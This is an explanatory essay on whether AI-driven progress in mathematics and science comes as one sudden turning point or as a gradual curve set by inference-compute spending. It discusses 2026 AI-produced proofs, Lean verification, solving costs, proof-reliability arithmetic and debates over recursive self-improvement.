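# AI-driven scientific progress: a single inflection point, or a gradual curve set by compute spending

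## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform science disagree about the pace of the change. Some expect a single turning point, after which AI quickly answers most open questions. Others expect gradual progress that depends on how much computing people use on each question, and still others expect a jump with each new model. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and companies sometimes publish what a result cost.

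Two announcements in 2026 from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, illustrate the disagreement. In early August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. An unreleased OpenAI model found all ten with about $2,000 worth of computing at the company's public prices. Five weeks later, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that some 10,000 AI programs working together had settled a question about fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. The question was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving it in the "millions of dollars", according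 to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

AI may have crossed a threshold in the summer of 2026, with both announcements coming after it. Or the two results may lie on one gradual curve, along which some problems are cheap to solve, one was very expensive, and many others would cost even more. Two results are too few to tell which is right, particularly since OpenAI changed both the model and the budget between them.

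### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered. A typical example is the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* distinguishes open problems from competition problems, which may be hard but have known answers. AI models solved five of the six competition problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

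How long a problem has been open is a poor guide to its difficulty. Some problems stay open because few people have tried to solve them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that mathematicians thought the ten August problems important but had given them relatively little attention.

A count of solved problems also means little without the number attempted. OpenAI described its ten results as a selection. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, confirmed in a post reproduced by thezvi that it had tried other major problems and failed, but he didn't say how many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by using a fixed list of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a set budget.

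Someone must also check that a solution is correct. Mathematicians increasingly do this with Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. Whoever writes the proof, human or AI, writes the theorem and every step of the argument as code. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows logically from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Mathematicians were using Lean this way before the recent AI results. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof of his, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

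The checker has become nearly indispensable for AI proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, runs to 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers over the proof and confirmed every step within a day. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one, but that takes far less work than reading the proof.

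Few other sciences have anything like this. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, points out in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work qualitatively. Where a field does have a single number to track, it usually concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check. The terms below apply to any science, but outside mathematics it is much harder to say what share of a set of problems AI has solved.

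### Compute, tokens and agents

Compute is the amount of computing that a task takes. Training compute is used to make a model, and the developer pays for it once. Inference compute, which many researchers call test-time compute, is used when the finished model works on a problem, and somebody pays for it again at every attempt.

A developer can partly substitute inference compute for training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a model made with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times the inference compute to do as well. This only works up to a point. In every release period the analysis covers, performance levelled off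 past a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any amount of inference compute.

Tokens are the usual unit for inference compute. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word, and AI companies charge by the million tokens. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI's attempts on all the problems in that round used about 300 billion. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes effort would cost $6.5 million, which is in line with what the executives told reporters. OpenAI has not published what its internal model costs to run.

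As OpenAI worded it, the August figure of $2,000 is the total for all ten problems, an average of $200 each. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* reads it the same way, but Willison (2026) read it as $2,000 per problem. OpenAI priced the tokens at the rates for Sol, an earlier model, though a version of Astra produced the solutions. The total covers only the tokens that led to solutions, not the failed attempts or the cost of developing the model.

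An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter and choosing each next step itself. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes two ways to use an agent's compute budget. A serial attempt is one long run, in which the agent can explore and fix its mistakes. Parallel attempts are many separate runs, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds. OpenAI combined the two for Navier–Stokes. Agents worked side by side in groups and exchanged messages, and staff used another AI tool to carry useful findings between groups.

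Clock time is a misleading measure of effort when many agents work in parallel, so tokens and dollars are better measures. The agents took 88 hours to find the proof, but 10,000 agents running for that long would do about as much work as one agent running continuously for a century.

### Logarithmic scales

Budgets that run from $200 to $6.5 million need a logarithmic scale, because on an ordinary axis where $200 took up one millimetre, $6.5 million would lie more than 32 metres away. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from $200 to $2,000 is as long as the step from $2,000 to $20,000. On this scale, the average August problem and Navier–Stokes are about four and a half steps apart. If Willison's reading of the August figure were correct, the gap would still be about three and a half steps.

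Researchers who study inference compute plot performance against compute in most of their graphs. AISI, for example, plots the share of test tasks a model solves against the tokens it uses, on an axis where each mark stands for ten times as many tokens as the last. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a conference talk, Brown argues that evaluators across the field should publish the whole curve, because a single score doesn't show how much a model's performance depends on its compute budget.

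### Steps, staircases and S-curves

Suppose a graph plots the share of a fixed set of problems that AI can solve against either the date or the budget per problem. A step stays near zero, jumps at one point and then stays near the top. A staircase has several such jumps with flat stretches between them. An S-curve climbs slowly, then faster, then slowly again once few unsolved problems remain.

These shapes are easier to tell apart in theory than in data. A steep enough S-curve looks like a step, and a staircase with small, frequent steps looks like a ramp. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) predict a burst of progress from each generation of models but expect total progress to look smooth, partly because new models come out so quickly. The shape can also depend on which of the two possible axes is used. If many people start using a model with large budgets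 in the week of its release, a graph by date will show a sudden jump even if the model's results improve smoothly with budget.

Strictly, an "inflection point" is where a curve stops steepening and begins to flatten, but people also use the term loosely for any moment when progress speeds up sharply. Quanta Magazine used it loosely to describe the summer of 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) did the same, counting one in coding agents, one in general problem-solving and one in 3D modelling and game design, and wondered whether the newest model was a fourth. A loose inflection point implies faster progress to come, whereas at a strict one progress is already as fast as it will get.

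On a symmetric S-curve, the strict inflection point is at the middle. Symmetric here means that the upper half of the curve is the lower half turned upside down, so the curve flattens after the middle as much as it steepened before it. If the curve runs from 0 to 100 percent, the strict inflection point is therefore also the 50 percent crossing point, the date or budget at which AI solves half of the set.

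How fast AI passes that point is a separate question. It depends on each problem's compute requirement, which is the inference compute at which a given model would have an even chance of solving it. The table gives two invented sets of problems, one with similar compute requirements and one with widely different ones.

| Budget per problem | Share solved, similar solving costs | Share solved, widely spread solving costs |
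|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0% | 6% |
| $1,000 | 2% | 20% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $100,000 | 98% | 80% |
| $1,000,000 | 100% | 94% |

Both sets have their inflection point at $10,000. If the budget people can afford grows tenfold every year, the share solved in the widely spread set takes two years to rise from 20 to 80 percent. In the other set, the same rise takes less than nine months, and anyone checking once a year would see something close to a step. Someone who expects a single turning point and someone who expects a gradual curve could therefore agree on the date of the halfway mark but disagree about how quickly the share rises before and after it.

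The inflection point may not fall at the halfway mark. If a model could not solve 40 percent of the problems at any budget, its curve would level off at 60 percent, with the inflection point at 30 percent and the 50 percent crossing later. Whether the curve has an inflection point also depends on the scale of the spending axis. In the widely spread set, the 30 percentage points gained between $1,000 and $10,000 cost an extra $9,000, while the next 30 cost an extra $90,000. These gains look like equal parts of a steady climb on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary dollar axis the curve flattens from the start and has no inflection point.

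### The three accounts

According to the single-turning-point account, AI will pass one threshold and then solve most open problems within a short time. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki gave an extreme version in August 2026, predicting that AI would settle about 99 percent of current questions by the end of the year (quoted by METR).

According to the gradual account, the share of problems solved rises smoothly as people spend more compute on each problem. With each larger budget, some harder problems become solvable, which is how AISI describes its own test results.

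On the jump-per-model account, each new model quickly solves the problems within its reach and then stalls until the next model arrives. Cunningham and Shetty compare the model to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height and leaves the higher ones to people or a taller robot.

### Timeline, summer 2025 to November 2026

- July 2025: several AI models solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
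- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) says "shook the mathematical world".
- July 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, disproves the Jacobian conjecture with the model Claude Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- August 2026: OpenAI publishes its ten results.
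- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announces its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge, again working with Claude, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

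## The case for a single turning point

People who see a single turning point usually begin with how abruptly mathematics changed in 2026. In January Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged that AI models were at about the level of a contest problem. That judgement was obsolete by May, according to The Algorithmic Bridge (2026), and Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* also dates the change to the middle of that month. In March 2025 the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu had bet Litt that within five years AI would write number theory papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 of inference compute each. Besiroglu's own median estimate was just after 2030. Litt conceded in August 2026, thezvi reports, because he thought such a paper was only a matter of time, though none existed yet.

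On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them proved a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, a result the mathematician Tim Santens had thought was "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the upheaval unprecedented in the history of science.

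All of this is evidence that something changed quickly, but the single-turning-point account also includes the prediction that most of the remaining open problems will soon be solved.

### Naskręcki's forecast

Bartosz Naskręcki, who works at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, spent nearly 20 years developing a problem that he contributed to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* reported that in March 2026 the OpenAI model GPT-5.4 solved it in one of 11 attempts, and that Naskręcki called this "my personal move 37", a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

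Naskręcki's 99 percent forecast followed five months later. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes him as expecting AI to prove more than 1,000 conjectures a month, with the number constantly growing, and at least a million by the end of the year. He made the forecast unusually easy to test by fixing the set of questions, so those asked after August don't count.

The forecast depends on extremely fast growth. A steady 1,000 results a month from August to December would give only 5,000. To reach a million in those five months, output would have to grow more than fivefold every month.

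With less than four weeks of the year left, the forecast has almost certainly failed. The October release is the best test, because the number of problems attempted is public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems in the release and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The full solutions, about 234, are about 6 percent of the 4,000.

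That figure probably understates what AI could do with current questions. The model used only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, and major problems are presumably harder than typical ones. But neither point seems likely to close the gap between 6 percent and 99 percent. Some of the most famous problems also remain open. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems before 2026, and AI helped to solve two more by the end of November, leaving four unsolved. Naskręcki was much closer on the starting rate, since 234 full solutions in one release is within a factor of five of his 1,000 a month.

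Others expect a similarly sudden change but don't give a percentage. After the August results, Yu Bai of OpenAI predicted an "avalanche", and the financier Alexander Gerko predicted 50 years of mathematical progress in two years. The journalist Kevin Roose thought almost nobody was taking seriously the possibility that models would go through every discipline as they were going through mathematics. thezvi collected all three remarks.

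Some of the most accomplished mathematicians also believe that their field has changed permanently. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, said that all his avenues of research "are now gone", according to Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in July 2026, told Quanta Magazine that he worries the field is in jeopardy (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026). Both know their own areas in far more detail than any benchmark could capture. But a mathematician can lose a research programme to AI while most of the world's open problems remain unsolved, so their testimony is stronger evidence for an abrupt change than for Naskręcki's 99 percent.

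### Mowshowitz's threshold

Zvi Mowshowitz gives a reason to expect a sharp change. He argues in thezvi that a model crosses a threshold once people can point it at problems without knowing where the answer lies. He calls this ability "The Juice", and his first example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security holes in software. Other models can often find a hole when shown the exact code that contains it. Mythos can search without that help and combine several holes into a working attack. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find attacks overnight and woke up to a complete one, according to a company announcement that METR quotes in *How much has discovery accelerated?*.

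Mowshowitz thinks that Astra has a similar ability in mathematics. Below the threshold, experts have to guess which problems a model can solve, so the number of attempts depends on how much time they have. Once a model passes it, a company can give the model a long list of problems and see which ones it solves. The model may then solve many at once, including some that older models could have solved if anyone had asked. Alpöge showed that such problems existed by having Claude Fable solve five of OpenAI's ten August problems within a day, using a generic prompt and no internet access.

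However, his experiment also supports the opposing case, because if an existing model could solve half of the problems, the threshold may not have been crossed with Astra's release. The mathematician Elliot Glazer suspected that Astra was not a step change from Sol, and that OpenAI got the ten results through a concerted effort to get everything it could out of the model. Mowshowitz himself thought that outsiders had too little information to decide.

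The October release shows much more clearly what happens above the threshold. According to OpenAI's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single AI agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt. The model also found useful methods in unexpected places. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts that a favourite trick of his, and two papers that use it, appeared in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

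The ability Mowshowitz describes is real, and OpenAI has used it on thousands of problems. Yet the company published no results for more than 90 percent of the problems on the list. Once AI crosses his threshold, every problem is worth trying and a burst of solutions follows, but the burst can end with most of the list unsolved.

The threshold may also be less sharp than the prompts make it seem. METR warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise people put into choosing the problems, training the model and checking the solutions.

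### Long proofs and small errors

Even without a change in how people use AI, small improvements in accuracy could produce a sudden jump in the number of problems solved. A single wrong step can ruin a proof. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p* to the power *n*. For a proof with 100 steps, the chance of success is 0.6 percent when the model is 95 percent reliable at each step. It rises to 37 percent at 99 percent reliability and to 90 percent at 99.9 percent.

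Raising the model's success rate on single steps from 95 to 99.9 percent would hardly be noticeable in a test of those steps, but the model would go from almost always failing to complete a proof to almost always succeeding.

Some evidence suggests that AI has an advantage in holding long arguments together. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that he had found it taxing to keep many things in mind and make them fit in his own proofs. He said AI can manage a more sophisticated construction.

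Whether this produces one turning point depends on how much problems differ in length. The table shows the results of the same formula for proofs of four lengths.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
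| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A proof ten times as long needs an error rate per step about ten times lower for the same chance of success. Going from even odds on 10-step proofs to even odds on 10,000-step proofs therefore requires cutting the error rate roughly a thousandfold. If the error rate halved every three months, that would take about two and a half years, and the many separate thresholds would together form a fairly smooth curve.

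Success on a single problem also rises gradually. To raise the chance of finishing a 100-step proof from 10 to 90 percent, the model's error rate per step must fall 22-fold, from 2.3 percent to about 0.1 percent. At the same pace of improvement, this would take about 13 months. The need to get every step right produces a sudden jump only if errors fall much faster than that, or if a developer cuts them sharply in one new model.

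The real lengths seem to vary a great deal. Among the October papers, Leech and colleagues describe a 199-page proof of the weak Riemann result and a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so the full argument is longer than 62 pages.

The formula assumes that every error is fatal, but authors can often repair a faulty proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others. Long proofs are therefore easier than the formula implies.

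It also treats all steps as equally hard. Suppose that 99 steps of a proof are routine and one needs an idea that the model finds once in a hundred attempts. The model will finish the proof at most 1 percent of the time, however reliable it becomes at the routine steps. Many of the hardest problems may be like this. As of July 2026, even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By then, AI had solved three of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved research mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who helps choose those problems, hopes many of them will force a model to invent new techniques.

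### When extra attempts become useful

A model that can identify its own correct answers doesn't need to be reliable. GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem once in 11 attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-eleven chance of success. Without a way to check the answers, picking one at random would be right only 9 percent of the time, however many attempts the model made. With a perfect checker, the chance of finding a correct answer would be about 65 percent after 11 attempts and 91 percent after 25.

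A threshold could appear as a model gets better at checking its own proofs. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 percent of its attempts, and it always recognises a correct proof but also accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones. Only about 17 percent of the proofs it accepts will be right, so extra attempts mostly give people more wrong proofs to read. If it accepts only 0.1 percent of the wrong proofs, about 91 percent of the accepted ones will be right, and many more attempts become worthwhile even though the model is no better at finding proofs.

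Self-checking reaches its tipping point when the rate of false acceptances falls to about the rate of real successes, so that about half of the accepted proofs are correct. As with chained reliability, this threshold differs from problem to problem. Real successes are rarer on harder problems, so a checker good enough for one problem may be useless for a harder one. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would need to reject at least 99.99 percent of its wrong proofs to reach the threshold.

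Mathematics can avoid much of this, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts essentially no wrong proofs. OpenAI's model wrote Lean versions of its arguments for the ten August results, and 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. If self-checking were the only obstacle, anyone willing to pay for enough attempts should now be able to solve mathematical problems.

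Epoch AI has tested repeated attempts on its list of 68 important Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two when it had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups solved three more, and Lean checked every proof. Astra solved one of the three in two of four attempts and each of the other two in one of three. Repetition should help most on problems like these, which Astra solves only some of the time.

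Astra made 172 attempts at the other problems, usually two to five each, and solved none of them. An average success rate of 10 percent would have produced about 17 solutions. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 11 times as much as the original run, and raised the total from two solutions to five. A few attempts per problem can't rule out success after a thousand, but they show that a nearly perfect checker hasn't been enough to solve the whole list.

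Lean may be part of the difficulty. An OpenAI model's proof about Erdős's unit distance problem was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model that has found a correct proof may therefore run out of money while translating it into Lean.

Outside mathematics, the argument is strongest where a computer can test the answer, such as whether an attack on a piece of software works or whether a new algorithm is faster. Chemists and biologists often have to wait for an experiment, so a model can't quickly sort a thousand of its own hypotheses into good and bad.

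### AI that improves AI

The most ambitious version of the single-turning-point account relies on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. Much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, and AI models do more of this work every year. If they could do all of it, better algorithms would let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which would find still better algorithms. A strong enough loop could make AI far better at research of every kind, and solutions to most open problems would follow.

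Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that if current trends continue, people should prepare for models creative enough to replace human researchers in thinking up new directions. Mowshowitz thinks AI could then advance in subjects where answers are hard to check. A company that made training ten times as efficient could do so again several times, he argues, and could then afford to train its models separately in whatever they still did badly.

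Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the loop speeds up only if AI's research ability grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose that the quality of AI software, meaning how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips, doubles twice whenever cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of quality takes only about 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first took a year, the second would take eight and a half months, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years. But if quality doubles only once for every two doublings of effort, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

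Which case is realistic is partly an empirical question. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared the past rate of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it. They concluded that progress had probably outpaced effort, which would mean the software loop accelerates. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two larger loops, one that also improves chip designs and one that also expands chip production. The institute thinks the software loop is more likely than not to accelerate, and that the largest loop is very likely to do so eventually, though with longer delays.

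Acceleration does not always lead to an explosion. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example above, the twelfth doubling would take about eight days, which is little time to train a new model. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date.

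Returns could also diminish so steeply that feedback hardly matters. A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, describes an AI whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. The AI always keeps getting better at improving itself, but its intelligence grows only slightly faster than a straight line.

The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the real loop is much too weak. On current data, he says, it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and stronger again to run away. He reasons that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary merely to stop progress from slowing.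 Naam still expects very rapid progress. He also admits that he could be wrong about the loop, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he asks for better data.

Forethought and Naam disagree widely about a quantity that researchers can in principle measure, but the direct evidence doesn't yet settle it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a July 2025 workshop where some observers thought full automation was coming and others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

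Signs of a speed-up have since appeared. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It estimated that in the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of their working days produced more than an experienced engineer could do unaided in 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. But *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own work tasks in November met the standard it sets for employees. METR found no clear acceleration in public records of algorithm improvements, though companies may keep such discoveries to themselves.

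### How many AI researchers can work at once

Even if AI takes over all AI research, a million AI researchers may not work a million times as fast as one. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that most models of the feedback loop leave out this limit. In these models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

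AI research has similar bottlenecks. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, so extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't shorten any one of them. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they learn. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

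Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, and the outcome depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the growing research workforce, the explosion happens as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, it happens later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. The curve would then bend once and continue as steady exponential growth, and the remaining problems would take longer to solve.

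Trammell doesn't claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI agents can share code and results instantly, so the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. In the Navier–Stokes project, thousands of agents have already contributed to one proof. AI models may also develop better judgement about what to try, which would speed up research without adding researchers.

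Nobody has measured how many AI agents can work on a task before extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently.

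## The case for a gradual curve set by compute

The gradual account starts from the observation that the same model solves more problems when it can use more compute. Its best-known advocate is Noam Brown, who learned this from poker. In 2015, when Brown was at Carnegie Mellon University, his team's program Claudico lost an 80,000-hand match against four top professionals. His next program planned much more during play and won in 2017. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) compare this history with that of the board game Go, where AlphaGo Zero also owed much of its strength to searching ahead during play.

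### Why a score needs a budget

Brown stated his position most clearly in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (June 2026), where he said a model's capability is now "a function of how much money you put into it". He argued that spending $10 million on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would have achieved little more than spending $10, but that a current model can do far more with $10,000 than with $10, and more again with $10 million.

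A single benchmark score doesn't show how much compute a model used to reach it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it beat GPT-5.4 by only a few percentage points on some benchmarks, and for a few hours many people doubted that it was much better. Brown says the comparison was misleading because GPT-5.4 reasoned for much longer at maximum settings. When he adjusted for that, the gap was large. Developers can also raise a model's score by running it five times and keeping the best answer, which uses five times the compute without improving the model.

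Evaluators used to avoid the problem by letting each model run until it stopped improving. That is no longer practical, because current models can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks, and OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months. Brown anticipated this in 2025, when he pointed out in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that a test in which a model reasons for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours to run. If evaluators don't publish the whole curve, he wants them to at least state the budget in tokens, money or time. He also wants AI companies to allow for large budgets when they test models for dangerous abilities, because a model that seems harmless on a $10 budget may be dangerous on a $10,000 budget.

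METR (2026) describes several ways to turn such a curve into a single number. An evaluator can fix the budget and report the score, or fix the score and report the budget needed to reach it. A problem's solving cost is the budget that gives the model a 50 percent chance of solving it. OpenAI has published a curve for the unit distance problem that plots the probability of a solution against inference compute.

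### Brown on inflection points

Brown came closest to discussing a single turning point on the No Priors podcast, when he talked about research taste, the ability to choose promising directions. He thinks current models have little of it. But he said models had reached an inflection point in coding and mathematics where "suddenly it's actually good enough to be useful", and he would not be surprised if the same happened with research taste.

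He was using the term loosely and describing a separate point for each ability, not one for science as a whole. Usefulness can also change suddenly without a sudden change in ability. If checking a model's work takes half as long as doing the work oneself, the model starts to save time when its success rate passes 50 percent. Its users would notice a turning point even if the success rate had risen steadily for years.

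Brown expects the overall pace to be "kind of a gradual takeoff", because researchers will spend their time on whatever AI has not yet accelerated. If AI makes 80 percent of the work in a project a hundred times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did that 80 percent instantly, the speedup would be only five times. This limit rises gradually as AI takes over more of the remaining work.

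He also doubts that AI will improve itself overnight. Models do their best work in long runs, so each round of improvement takes time. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese report on a later interview, in September he called even a threefold speed-up in AI research enormous, though he didn't rule out a speed-up of 50 percent or a factor of ten.

### Depue's claim about whole fields

Brown's argument is mainly about how to measure a model. In July 2026 the AI researcher Will Depue made a similar claim about whole fields: progress in a field will depend largely on how much inference compute people apply to it. If he is right, fields will advance roughly in the order in which people pay for that compute, and there will be no single date on which AI transforms science.

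Mathematics offers some support. AI has been conspicuously successful in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, which includes many of Erdős's problems. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) doubts that models are fundamentally better at combinatorics than at other mathematics, and thinks the difference probably arose because people gave the database of Erdős problems about ten times as much attention.

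But people spend more on fields where they expect results, so a field may attract compute because its problems take little compute to solve. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to spend the same amount per problem in several fields and compare the share solved in each. Company policy also affects which problems get attention. Brown says OpenAI discourages its staff from spending all their time on open problems in mathematics and physics because it would rather they built better models.

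### Four ways to spend more compute

A bigger compute budget helps only if a model can use it. Rybin lists four ways to use extra compute when searching for a proof.

The simplest way to use more compute is to let a model reason for longer. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 30,000 tokens in ten minutes, well below the 400,000 that current models can process at once. It can use the extra tokens to work through cases, abandon dead ends and build on what it has already found. Rybin compares OpenAI's published results for longer reasoning with the results of taking the best of several separate answers, and finds that longer reasoning improves results more for the same compute.

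Developers can also run parallel copies of a model and combine their best ideas. Rybin suspects that GPT-5.5-Pro and Google's Gemini DeepThink do this with between five and 100 copies. The main advantage is speed. Brown explained in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) that nobody wants to wait three years for a response, so at some point it makes sense to use a team. The team is less efficient because no single agent has all the information. On some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time one agent would take, but at double the cost. Brown said that mathematics and web research divide up fairly well, but that 10,000 agents would probably be little help in writing a novel. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam is sceptical that large groups of agents will increase AI's capabilities dramatically.

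In a third approach, one copy of a model writes a proof, another looks for mistakes, and the first tries again. Google DeepMind's Aletheia and Peking University's Rethlas both work this way. The quality of the checker limits how well the approach works. METR cites research by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found that without an automatic checker, common ways of picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred samples.

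Finally, a developer can name an approach in the prompt, such as algebraic number theory or probability, and try many of them. Doing this might have solved the unit distance problem before OpenAI's unreleased model did. After the announcement, outsiders got GPT-5.5 to reach the same result by asking it to list possible strategies and then steering it along a promising one. Nobody had tried a general program that made GPT-5.5 pursue every strategy on its list, but Brown thinks one could have reached the result without steering, for between $1,000 and $100,000.

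The costs of these methods multiply when they are combined. In Rybin's example, 60,000 tokens of reasoning cost $1.80. He runs ten copies in parallel, multiplies by 20 for ten rounds of generating and checking, and repeats everything for ten different approaches. The total is $3,600 (Rybin's note gives $360, an arithmetic error). Increasing each of the four factors tenfold would cost 10,000 times as much, or $36 million for one problem.

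### From solving costs to a curve

Solving costs can vary just as widely. Suppose each attempt at a proof costs $50. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, it needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, so the solving cost is about $3,450. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it needs about 6,900, and the solving cost is nearly $350,000. METR describes a closely related measure, the "cost-of-pass" of Erol and colleagues (2025), which divides the price of an attempt by its chance of success to give the average cost of a success. In these two cases, that is $5,000 and $500,000.

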